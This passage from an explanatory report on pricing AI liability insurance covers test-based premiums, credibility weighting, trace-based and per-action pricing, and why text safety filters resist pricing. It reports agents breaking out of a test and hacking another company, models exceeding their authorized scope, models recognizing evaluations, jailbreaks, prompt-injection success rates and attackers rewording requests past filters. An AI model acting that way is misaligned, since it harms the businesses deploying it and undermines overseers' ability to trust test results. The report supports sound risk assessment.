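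The weak point in using test scores to set prices is the link between scores and losses. Proeve notes that a measured rate of false statements changes with the test set, evaluator, model version and business context, and says it has seen no public demonstration that such scores predict claims. In June 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose", according to Insurance Thought Leadership.

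Proeve also objects that Armilla and AIUC both test systems and insure them, so their results are not independent. An insurer that loses money on a bad test has a reason to test well, but this incentive is weaker for Armilla and AIUC than for the insurers that supply their capital.

### Are failures becoming rarer?

An insurer that charges by use needs to know whether failures per unit of use are rising or falling. Motor insurers can look up deaths per mile driven. Trout and colleagues tried to build an equivalent measure for generative AI, using public data from 2023 to 2025. Their incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and enforcement figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, such as the number of accounts banned. Their usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent, text processed and business spending on models.

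Between 2023 and 2025, an index of AI incidents rose from 1 to 3.77 and an index of AI usage rose from 1 to 19.26, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. With any one data series removed, the 2025 ratio was still between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level.

AI incidents probably did fall relative to usage, but the size of the fall is less certain. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press increasingly ignores routine AI failures, which would exaggerate the improvement. Newer models also process far more text for each answer, which inflates the usage figures. But the companies' enforcement figures include harms that they prevented, so the incident index may be too high. The one comparison that takes both figures from the same company shows much less progress. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions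 and reports per message fell by only 12.5%. Most of the data also concerns consumers, and businesses have good reason not to disclose their failures.

Even if the 80% fall is real, it would not make AI cover cheaper overall, because the number of incidents nearly quadrupled. An insurer that charged a flat annual premium could lose money while its customers' systems became safer per conversation. The ratio also doesn't measure how much each incident costs, and Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. They contrast a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful death suits of 2025.

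### Pricing the retailer's policy

Suppose the insurer believes that one in a million of the retailer's 10 million conversations a year ends in a harmful failure. At $2,000 each, those 10 failures produce the expected loss of $20,000 calculated earlier. If the agent and the sector are typical and there is no accumulation loading, all three adjustment terms equal 1. If 30% of the premium goes to expenses and profit, the premium is $20,000 ÷ 0.7, or about $28,600. Adding 30% to the expected loss instead would give a premium of $26,000, which would leave only $18,200 for claims after expenses and profit.

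Now suppose the insurer is less sure, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the true rate is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is one in 10,000. The expected loss is 0.9 × $20,000 + 0.1 × $2 million, or $218,000.

| What the insurer believes | Expected annual loss | Premium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is one in a million | $20,000 | $28,600 |
| 90% chance of one in a million, 10% chance of one in 10,000 | $218,000 | $311,400 |
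| The rate is one in 10,000 | $2 million | $2.86 million |

The insurer gives the high rate only a 10% chance, but that possibility multiplies the premium by almost 11 and accounts for about 92% of the expected loss. The resulting price of $311,400 is about a ninth of what the insurer would need if the high rate were true. It also invites adverse selection, because retailers that know their agents are safe will go without cover at that price.

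Testing can remove much of this doubt. If the true rate were one in 10,000, then 30,000 test conversations would produce three failures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. After 30,000 conversations without a failure, the insurer should therefore lower its probability for the high rate from 10% to about 0.6%, which reduces the expected loss to about $31,000 and the premium to about $45,000. Confirming with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take about 3 million conversations without a failure.

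This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones. If real customers phrase things differently, or if attackers study the agent and adapt, a clean result is weaker evidence that the agent is safe. An insurer that doubts the simulation will keep much of the extra charge however many clean conversations it sees. Such mismatches are a particular problem for text-based safety filters, because attackers can keep rewording a request until it gets through.

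### Learning from the customer's own record

After the policy starts, the insurer can also learn from what happens. The customer's own record may be too short to trust, but the average for all customers may not fit this one. Actuaries blend the two with a method called credibility weighting:

Estimated rate = Z × customer's own rate + (1 − Z) × wider average

Z = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Z is the weight on the customer's own record and lies between 0 and 1. *n* is the amount of experience, here the number of conversations, and *k* is the amount of experience at which the record and the wider average count equally. To find *k*, the actuary divides the ordinary random variation in one customer's results by the variance of the true rates across customers. The more customers differ, the smaller *k* is and the more seriously the insurer should take one customer's bad month, which is probably bad luck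 if customers are much alike.

For the retailer, the wider average is 10.9 failures per million conversations, the average of the insurer's two possible failure rates weighted by their probabilities. The random variation per conversation is about 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ and the variance between the two possible rates is about 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so *k* is about 12,400 conversations, which the agent handles in half a day. Suppose the agent handles 833,000 conversations in the first month and fails once, a rate of 1.2 per million. Z is then 0.985 and the blended estimate is 1.34 failures per million. The expected annual loss falls to about $27,000 and the premium to about $38,000.

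A business with a busy AI agent can therefore build a convincing record much faster than a shopkeeper with one building, who might wait decades for a fire. Small customers build a record more slowly. A shop whose agent handles 10,000 conversations a year would have a Z of only 0.45 after twelve months, so its price would still depend mostly on the wider average.

In practice, the insurer can count only the failures that someone notices. A wrong refund should show up in the accounts within days, but a person whose address leaked may not sue for two years. The record may also stop being useful when the retailer replaces the model, which could happen several times during a one-year policy. Insurers could test the agent again after each change and use the new result instead of the wider average. For most AI risks they have little choice, since no reliable average exists yet.

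### Charging for ambiguity

The $218,000 figure already averages over the insurer's uncertainty about the failure rate, but underwriters often charge extra when they don't trust the probabilities. Kunreuther and other researchers tested this by asking professional underwriters to price hypothetical risks, some with a firm probability and others with an uncertain one. The underwriters tended to ask for more when the probability was uncertain, even if the best estimate was the same. If the retailer's insurer added 25% for this reason, the premium would rise from about $311,400 to $389,300.

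The extra charge makes sense as compensation for the parameter risk described earlier, even though two risks with the same best estimate have the same expected loss. An insurer that misjudges the failure rate makes the same error on every similar policy, so it needs extra capital in case its estimate is wrong.

Surveys that ask underwriters to price hypothetical policies are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size, because the respondents aren't competing for customers. A new AI insurer may accept thin margins to undercut competitors and win its first customers.

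### How nuclear insurers managed with little data

Insurers have priced new technologies with little claims data before. Of the cases Trout reviews, the most encouraging is nuclear power. In the 1950s, American insurers pooled their money to cover reactors, which had no record of serious accidents to base prices on. In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (1981), Chernick, Fairley and colleagues used the premiums to infer how likely insurers thought an accident was. According to Trout, they found that insurers were charging as if each reactor would suffer serious core damage about once in 400 years of operation. The most recent official study at the time, from 1975, had estimated once in 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is the difference between a serious accident every four years and one every 200 years. Trout describes the gap as two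 orders of magnitude, but it is 50-fold.

Trout concludes that the insurers were closer to the truth, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992). For each near miss, analysts estimated the probability that it would have led to core damage, then added up these probabilities for each year. The result therefore depends partly on expert judgment.

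The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, a tenth of the rate the premiums implied and five times the official estimate. The insurers' figure may still have been right for American reactors in the 1970s, since operators made them safer after Three Mile Island. But premiums also include loadings for uncertainty and capital, so an accident rate inferred from a premium will be too high unless those loadings are removed.

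The nuclear insurers also had advantages that AI insurers lack. Policy limits protected them from the largest losses, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added a government backstop. They formed a single pool with no competitors, so they could expect to recover from a large claim by charging more for years afterward. Their engineers inspected each site and could add a surcharge to its premium. Reactors also change slowly enough for an inspection to stay useful, whereas an AI insurer might test a model in January that the customer replaces by March. The nuclear record shows that cautious pricing and firm limits can keep insurers in business without much data, but it doesn't show that insurers would find the right price for AI.

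Trout's other cases suggest that recognizing a risk matters more than having data about it. Cyber insurers had short records in 2017, yet claims came to only 32.4% of premiums that year, despite the NotPetya attack. They managed this with scenarios and careful exclusions, and Zhu expects AI insurance to develop similarly. By contrast, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge before September 2001, and the attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Silent AI coverage is more like the terrorism case, because insurers are carrying the risk without charging for it.

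### Pricing from records of what agents do

Two proposals from 2026 would base prices on an agent's actual behavior. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) uses traces, which are logs of the tools an agent used and the messages it sent during a task. Software classifies each action by type, such as reading, writing or deleting, and scores it on how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.

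Fixed rules combine these scores with the customer's assets and the policy terms:

Expected claim = probability of loss × attribution × insured share × average payout after the deductible and limit

Attribution is a discount for losses that are hard to trace to the agent. The premium is the expected claim plus a margin and a loading based on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

The researchers tested this on 25,000 simulated tasks for four types of customer. Pricing from traces cut the average error to $569 per task, from $17,700 when every user of a product paid the same price. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. On 1,000 real traces from coding agents, pricing from traces again had much smaller errors, even for types of customer that the researchers had left out of the calibration.

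These results are much weaker evidence than they look. No claims were available, so Xu and colleagues used their own rules to calculate each "true" loss from the same trace that they used to set the price. The price was therefore bound to come close to the loss. The trace was also a record of the task being priced, which an insurer setting a premium in advance would not have. Experts reviewed 300 of the calculated labels and accepted 295, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

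On 5,000 coding runs, the trace score reached 0.637 for ranking risky runs above safe ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A neural network trained on the same kind of data scored only 0.676. Traces of this sort evidently contain some information about risk, but not enough to support fine distinctions in price.

The study is more persuasive on the limits of pricing. Accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses, because they only changed who paid for them. On the real coding traces, those losses fell by 72% when the system could stop a risky task for review, although the study's assumptions also determine the size of this effect. Accurate prices also did not keep the simulated insurer solvent without an explicit loading for extreme losses. With the heaviest loading reported, premiums covered claims and costs 79.8% of the time, and fewer customers bought the policy.

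Xu and colleagues restrict the method to agents with a defined role and fixed permissions. They prove that the number of past tasks an insurer needs grows with the number of features in the trace. A refund agent with six tools might build up enough comparable tasks, but a general assistant that can do anything on a computer would not.

### Pricing each action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) puts a price on every action before the agent takes it. The software first sorts actions into seven classes, including reading data, changing a record, destroying data, paying out a large sum and making a commitment to an outsider. Each risky class has a safe alternative, such as drafting a large refund and waiting for a person to approve it.

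The agent starts with a budget of reserve capital. When it proposes a risky action, the software sets a charge by cautiously estimating how much worse the outcome could be than under the safe alternative. If the charge fits within the remaining budget, the action goes ahead and the budget shrinks. Otherwise the agent must use the safe alternative, or a person takes over. The charge is money held against a possible loss, so it is closer to an insurer's reserve than to a premium.

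Chen tried the system on database tasks, simulated refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks from a public benchmark. The database test is the most detailed, with 360 recorded runs by three models. Without any control, the average loss ranged from $988 to $1,226 across the models. With a budget of up to 5,500 units, the software allowed no risky actions and no losses occurred. Between 5,750 and 6,250 units, it allowed some changes to records, and the average loss was $153 to $227. At 6,500 units, the rate of destructive actions jumped from zero to 53%, and the average loss reached $947, not far below the loss without any control.

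In this test the budget worked much like an on-off switch. Deleting a database table required a reserve of about 6,400 units, so the agent could not do it with a smaller budget and often did it with a larger one. The zero losses at low budgets are unsurprising, since an agent barred from risky actions can't cause much damage. The system needed 289 units to release half of the agent's authority in the least demanding environment and 6,457 in the most demanding, so an insurer would have to calibrate it separately for each use.

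The method assumes that every action passes through the pricing software, so it offers no protection if an attacker steals credentials and bypasses the software. Reading data uses none of the reserve budget, and Chen leaves privacy losses to future work. For the retailer, the system could therefore price a large refund but not a leaked address. The losses in the experiments come from test scenarios, not from claims.

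Neither paper names an insurer that uses its method. Xu and colleagues say that theirs is not an insurance product, and Chen presents a framework for evaluation. Both methods also require detailed access to what a customer's agent does, which may be hard to get. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, customers worry that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a claim dispute. Insurers also have a reason not to look, because an insurer that finds a weakness in a customer's system and fails to act on it could be sued.

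## Why is a text-based safety filter hard to price?

Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples puts a text-based safety filter on its customer-service agent and asks for a lower premium. The insurer has to estimate how many harmful failures the filter will let through in a year and what they will cost.

### How a filter decides what to block

Most filters are classifiers, models trained on texts that people have labeled harmful or harmless. The filter gives each message a score, say between 0 and 1, for each category of harm, such as hate speech or self-harm. If a score passes a chosen threshold, the filter blocks or flags the message. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) gives OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard as typical examples. Such filters are easy to update and to attach to a model,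 but they depend on a fixed list of categories and a limited set of labeled examples, so they can miss subtle harm and harm in multilingual text.

A filter score of 0.7 means that a message resembles the harmful training examples more closely than a message with a score of 0.3 does. It doesn't mean that seven in ten such messages will hurt somebody, let alone lead to a claim. The company using the filter has to choose the score above which a message is treated as harmful.

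A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose that without a filter, 1,000 of the retailer's 10 million conversations a year would end in a harmful failure costing $2,000, and that each false alarm costs $4 because an employee has to take over the conversation. These figures and the catch rates below are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations missed | Cost of misses | Harmless conversations blocked | Cost of false alarms | Total cost |
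| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 200 | $400,000 | 10,000 | $40,000 | $440,000 |
| 0.5 | 50 | $100,000 | 100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.2 | 10 | $20,000 | 500,000 | $2 million | $2.02 million |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks 950 harmful conversations and 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the conversations it blocks are harmful. Harmful conversations are so rare that even a 1% false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct blocks.

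An uninsured retailer would set the filter's threshold at 0.9, which has the lowest total cost, but an insurer that pays for the misses would prefer 0.2. Once the retailer has full cover, it bears only the cost of false alarms and could save money by raising the threshold above 0.9. This is moral hazard, and it requires changing only one number in a settings file. The insurer can write the threshold into the policy, but it then has to check the setting, and a new version of the filter may give the same message a different score.

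False alarms have a commercial cost. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that extra security checks "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). In November it tightened restrictions on cybersecurity requests for the successor, GPT-6.2. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. An insurer that demands a very low threshold is therefore asking its customer to give up some business.

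### What a clean test proves

If the filter works well, failures are rare, and a test of ordinary size may find none. That result is weaker than it sounds. Call the true failure rate *p*, and suppose that the insurer runs *n* independent test conversations that resemble the real ones. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance equal to 5%:

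(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3 ÷ *n*, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Test conversations without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a year for the retailer | Annual loss |
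| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | $60 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | $6 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 | $600,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 | $60,000 |

Even if a vendor reports no failures in 10,000 tests, the retailer could still lose $6 million a year. The insurer would need a million conversations without a failure to lower that upper bound to $60,000.

An insurer wouldn't just charge $6 million, because the bound is a cautious figure rather than a forecast. With no failures to count, the forecast depends heavily on what the insurer believed before the test. The insurer in the earlier pricing example, which considered only two possible failure rates, expected a loss of about $31,000 after 30,000 clean conversations. An insurer that started out treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would expect about $667,000 after the same test. Both have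 done the arithmetic correctly. Most underwriters would find the second starting point too pessimistic, but they couldn't work out from the test by how much.

Checking a million test conversations at 30 seconds each would also take one person about four years. The insurer would probably use another model to grade the results, but that model would make mistakes too. If it missed half of the failures, a clean result on a million conversations would support a bound of only $120,000. The conversations also have to differ from one another, since 10,000 rewordings of 100 requests provide much less information than 10,000 separate requests.

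AI developers do report failure rates of zero. After its agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked another company, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. This is a large improvement, but if the evaluation had contained 300 cases, the rule of three would still allow a true rate as high as 1%. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

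### When real use differs from the test

The rule of three holds only if test conversations are a fair sample of real ones, and a model's results can vary greatly between tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within the scope of its task, in simulated cybersecurity work. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra carried out a simulated attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when the institute's researchers stated that anything not listed was out of scope. In OpenAI's test, the newer model had looked far safer than the older one. An insurer with only one of these results could have rated the two models in the wrong order for its customer's use.

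The same thing happens without any misbehavior. *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026) summarizes a panel of AI insurance specialists. At the panel, Sue Turner, a director of an insurance company, gave the example of Zillow's house-pricing algorithm, which worked in testing but then lost $300 million in market conditions that its training data didn't contain. Turner contrasted this with ordinary software, which fails the same way under the same conditions, so engineers can find a bug and remove it.

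Many filters also judge one message at a time, but Ramnauth and colleagues point out that a conversation can become harmful gradually even though each reply looks acceptable. They give the example of a mental health agent that is told to recommend professional help but fails to do so when the warning signs build up over several turns. Trout and colleagues likewise observe that a refusal that holds on the first prompt often weakens by the tenth. If an insurer charges by the conversation but tests only single messages, its tests don't measure the risk it is pricing.

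### Adversaries who adapt

A text-based safety filter is harder to price than a sprinkler system because attackers adapt to the filter, while fires don't adapt to sprinklers. People who want something from an AI system study its filter, and they have repeatedly found ways past filters that companies had deployed. This raises the failure rate and also makes it hard to estimate from a test, where the attacks are fixed in advance. In real use, attackers drop the attempts that fail and repeat the ones that work, so a filter that stopped 99% of a test set might stop almost nothing a month after somebody finds and shares an attack from the other 1%.

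Suppose ordinary mistakes cause ten harmful failures a year at the retailer, and there is a 5% chance each year that somebody shares a way past the filter, causing 5,000 failures before the retailer closes the gap. The expected annual loss is $20,000 from ordinary mistakes plus $500,000 from shared bypasses. Yet in 19 years out of 20, claims would total about $20,000. The credibility method from the previous section would make the estimate worse. It assumes that failures arrive independently, although those from a shared bypass arrive in a burst, so after one quiet year it would put more than 99% of the weight on the retailer's own record.

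Independent tests of resistance to attack do provide useful information. In tests by the startup Gray Swan, the chance that prompt injection succeeded across 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Other things being equal, an insurer should charge less for an agent built on the Gemini model. But to estimate the number of claims, it also needs to know how many attacks the retailer will face. With 100 attacks a year, the expected loss would be $4,600 for the stronger model and $188,600 for the weaker one. With 10,000, the expected loss would be $460,000 even for the stronger model. Nobody knows the number of attacks in advance, and it depends partly on the safeguard itself, because attackers tend to target systems they can breach.

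Attackers can also try again. If a filter stops 97% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 20 times has a 46% chance of getting through, and a person who tries 100 times has a 95% chance. Most tests report the success rate per attempt, and an insurer can learn little from that about the success rate per attacker.

### One correct answer and many

Scores from a single try can overstate reliability even when nobody is attacking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants.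 The gap between what a model could do at best and what it did consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Part of the fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors are random. The questions are also harder for models than typical questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. And 73% of the wrong answers concerned images, so the result is more relevant to a retailer whose customers send photos of damaged goods than to one whose agent reads only text. An insurer that charges per conversation can still use an average error rate, but it shouldn't assume that an agent that handled a refund request correctly in a test will do the same with the next version of that request.

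### Models that recognize tests

A filter will normally give a message the same score in a test as in real use, but the model behind it may behave differently in the two settings. This affects the insurer's measurement because the number of harmful messages that reach customers depends on how many the model produces as well as how many the filter stops.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognizing that it was in a test) than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's awareness was already high enough to trouble outside testers. According to the AI news site Transformer, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests of that model were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

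Test awareness can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns that the 2025 model associated with fake or suspicious situations. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often, although it still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the opposite error. Models that often reasoned about how someone would grade them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, possibly because they misunderstood what the test was for.

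An insurer can't correct a test score by adding a standard safety margin, because it doesn't know whether the score is too high or too low. It may still be able to use the scores to rank models, since OpenAI found that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. A ranking can justify charging one customer less than another, but the insurer can't calculate either premium from it.

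More realistic tests should help. Financial Express reports that OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's coding work and found about half as many serious warning flags as with GPT-5.6 Sol. A retailer could run a similar test using its past customer conversations. But even if 54,000 conversations produced no failures, the rule of three means the true failure rate could still be high enough to cause a loss of $1.1 million a year.

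### Changes during the policy

A test result applies to one version of a system, and the versions change quickly. OpenAI published four safety documents in 11 weeks: the GPT-6 Astra system card on September 3, 2026; *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7; *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26; and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. If the retailer moved to a new model each time and the insurer wanted a million clean conversations for each, the tests would equal 40% of the retailer's real traffic for the year.

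Newer versions aren't always safer. OpenAI's early tests found that GPT-6.2 was worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, and the company adjusted when the model refuses requests. Changing the surrounding software can matter as much as changing the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a set of abstract puzzles with software OpenAI supplied, but 62.7% with the standard version. Those puzzles measure ability, not safety, but there is no obvious reason why safety results should be less sensitive to the software.

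The insurer can require the retailer to keep one version for the policy year, if the developer still offers it, or to report changes and repeat the tests. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could tell insurers which version a customer is running and whether the provider's own content filter is on. This would at least reveal a customer who got a discount for a filter and then switched it off.

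### What a miss costs

A filter reduces how often harmful messages get through, but not how much damage each one can do. The same kind of miss might expose one address or a whole customer database, depending on what the agent can access. A chatbot's bad advice might lead to a complaint or to a death. Trout and colleagues think the wrongful death suits now before the courts could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

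Rare, expensive misses can account for most of the price. If one miss in 1,000 costs $5 million and the rest cost $2,000 each, the average cost per miss is about $7,000. A retailer with ten misses a year would have a $5 million miss about once a century, so one is unlikely to appear in its claims record or in a test of reasonable size. A policy limit would cap what the insurer pays for such a loss, but the retailer would have to cover the rest.

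The failures that the filter misses may also cost more than the ones it stops. Crude abuse is easier for a classifier to catch than polite, well-written financial advice that is wrong, and the wrong advice could easily cost more. An insurer that multiplies the old average cost per failure by the new, lower number of failures might therefore charge too little. No published claims data shows whether this effect is large.

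### Who decides that a text was harmful?

A wrong refund can be measured from the accounts, but whether a reply was harmful is often a matter of opinion. Ramnauth and colleagues note that different groups can disagree about what is acceptable. Such disagreement matters more when failures are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is clearly a failure, and two competent reviewers disagree about 1% of the rest. A test of 10,000 conversations would then contain one agreed failure and about 100 disputed ones, so the measured failure rate could be anything from 0.01% to about 1%, depending on how the disputed ones are counted.

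How a filter defines hate speech matters less for ordinary liability claims than for test results. A liability insurer pays when its customer owes somebody money, and courts have long experience of deciding that and don't need to agree with the filter's definition. It is often harder to establish what caused the loss. Some insurers may exclude failures of the underlying foundation model to avoid many claims at once, but Trout and colleagues say that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell such a failure from a customer's own configuration error. At the panel that Buckley summarizes, Turner raised the same difficulty for hospitals, where the blame could fall on the hospital, the software vendor, the data supplier or the clinician who followed the advice.

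### Adding a second filter

If one filter misses 1% of harmful messages, it seems that a second filter with the same miss rate should reduce the total to 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. That is correct only if the two filters make their mistakes independently. When both miss a share *p* of harmful messages, the share that gets past both is:

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both filters miss exactly the same messages. For the retailer, with 1,000 harmful conversations a year before filtering, the results are:

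| Correlation between errors | Harmful messages that pass both filters | Expected annual loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% | $200 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | $2,200 |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | $6,100 |
| 1 | 1% | $20,000 |

A correlation of only 0.1 between two filters' failures makes the expected loss about 11 times as high as it would be if they failed independently. Some correlation is likely, because developers often train filters on similar examples with similar categories, and because an oddly worded message can confuse both. Attackers raise the correlation further by keeping only the messages that get past both filters.

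An insurer can measure how often both filters miss the same harmful message by running them on the same messages. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.01% get past both, it would need 30,000 different harmful messages, each caught by at least one filter. A second filter also adds false alarms. Two filters that each block 1% of harmless messages will together block almost 2% if their errors are independent. Ramnauth and colleagues add that many of the checks in such layered systems are error-prone, and that stacking them can slow the system down and annoy its users. A second filter is usually worth something, but an insurer shouldn't set a discount by multiplying the two miss rates.

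### Why can insurers cover human error?

Insurers have long covered people whose behavior nobody can guarantee. Surgeons get malpractice cover without first operating on a million test patients, and insurers cover firms whose clerks may misread instructions or be tricked by criminals into sending money to the wrong account. It isn't obvious why insurers should demand more from a filter.

Anesthesia is a good test of the comparison because its failures were frequent and severe. According to Trout and colleagues, anesthesia killed about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s, which equals the higher of the retailer's two failure rates. Insurers kept covering anesthesiologists, although premiums rose. Insurers and the profession responded with the Closed Claims Project, which pooled confidential claims and used them to identify safer practices. Doctors who adopted those practices got premium reductions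 of 15% to 25%. By the 1990s the death rate had fallen to about one in 100,000, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage had fallen from 56% to 32%. Many people regard the project as a major cause of the improvement.

The doctors' insurers had no guarantee of how any doctor would behave, but they had claims from many doctors who did similar work, and whose methods changed slowly enough that one year's claims helped predict the next few years'. Filters have no comparable record. Leung and colleagues mention two open-source filter projects, Meta's LlamaFirewall and OpenGuardrails, both described by their developers as experimental. AI insurers could pool claims as the anesthesia project did, but by the time a lawsuit over a 2026 filter settles, the customer will probably have replaced the filter several times.

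Licensing helps with people too. A medical or legal exam has a few hundred questions at most, far too few to prove a low error rate by the rule of three. The exam still works because human abilities tend to be correlated, so a person who can pass a hard exam can almost always do the easy parts of the job. That inference is much less safe for AI. Kelly and colleagues built their test because models that solve advanced mathematics still fail at tasks that most people find trivial. Licensed professionals can also lose their license and their career. A filter's developer has a reputation to protect, but that constrains any one decision less. Insurers can set their own entry requirements. According to Buckley, Armilla has refused applicants whose controls were immature and whose uses it couldn't assess with confidence.

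The biggest difference between employees and an AI agent is that employees make mistakes more independently. Trout and colleagues concede that employees fall for phishing emails, but note that nobody updates all employees at the same moment. Suppose the retailer employs 1,000 clerks instead of an AI agent, and each has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the refund rules and making 100 wrong refunds in a year. On average, ten clerks will make 1,000 wrong refunds between them, and in 95% of years the total will be between about 400 and 1,600. If one model with the same 1% chance of misunderstanding the rules does all their work, the average is still 1,000, but each year has a 99% chance of no wrong refunds and a 1% chance of 100,000. The insurer therefore loses the benefit of pooling within a single customer, as well as across customers that use the same model.

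Human errors can also be correlated. A bad training manual can mislead every clerk in a company, and insurers manage that risk by limiting the total they will pay. AI systems also have advantages for an insurer: they can keep complete logs, testers can question them at any hour, and one correction fixes every copy. Insurers don't need a guarantee of behavior, as the objection says. But to insure against human error, they have relied on long records and many separate decision makers, and a filter on a single AI agent provides neither.

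### Losses that insurers can price

For small losses that happen often, the lack of a long record hardly matters. Suppose one in 1,000 of the retailer's conversations contains a wrong answer about a delivery date or a price, and the retailer settles each complaint with a $20 voucher. That makes 10,000 failures a year, at a cost of $200,000. The agent handles 100,000 conversations in less than four days, enough to produce about 100 failures and estimate the failure rate to within about 20%. After a month, the estimate would be within about 7%. If a new version of the filter performs worse, the insurer can see the change in the voucher bill within days and adjust the price.

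This works for losses that the retailer notices quickly, that cost about the same each time, and that outsiders have little reason to cause, such as staff time spent on wrongly blocked conversations. It is less likely to work for small cash refunds, because a fraudster who finds a gap in the filter can claim thousands of them.

However, the retailer has little reason to insure a loss this predictable. With 30% of the premium going to expenses and profit, the retailer would pay about $286,000 to cover $200,000 of vouchers and avoid random fluctuations of about $2,000 a year. Biener and Eling raise this objection to insuring very frequent losses.

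A better policy would leave the retailer to pay for ordinary vouchers and pay out only if the annual bill exceeded, say, $300,000, up to a maximum of $1 million. This would give the retailer protection against a bad update that makes wrong answers ten times as common, which would raise its bill to $2 million over a full year. The insurer would have to estimate how often updates go that badly wrong, but it could learn this from a few dozen customers that each update their systems several times a year, provided that they don't all rely on the same model. It could not price the risk of a leaked customer database this way. It could still cover that risk with a low limit and a cautious premium, but it would base the price mostly on its own judgment and very little on the filter's test results.

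## Are limits enforced by hardware or outside code easier to insure?

When something outside the model, such as a payment system, restricts what an agent can do, an underwriter can sometimes work out the most the agent could lose, even if they can't tell how often a filter will fail. Such limits make some AI losses much easier to insure but don't help with others.

### What a refund cap tells an underwriter

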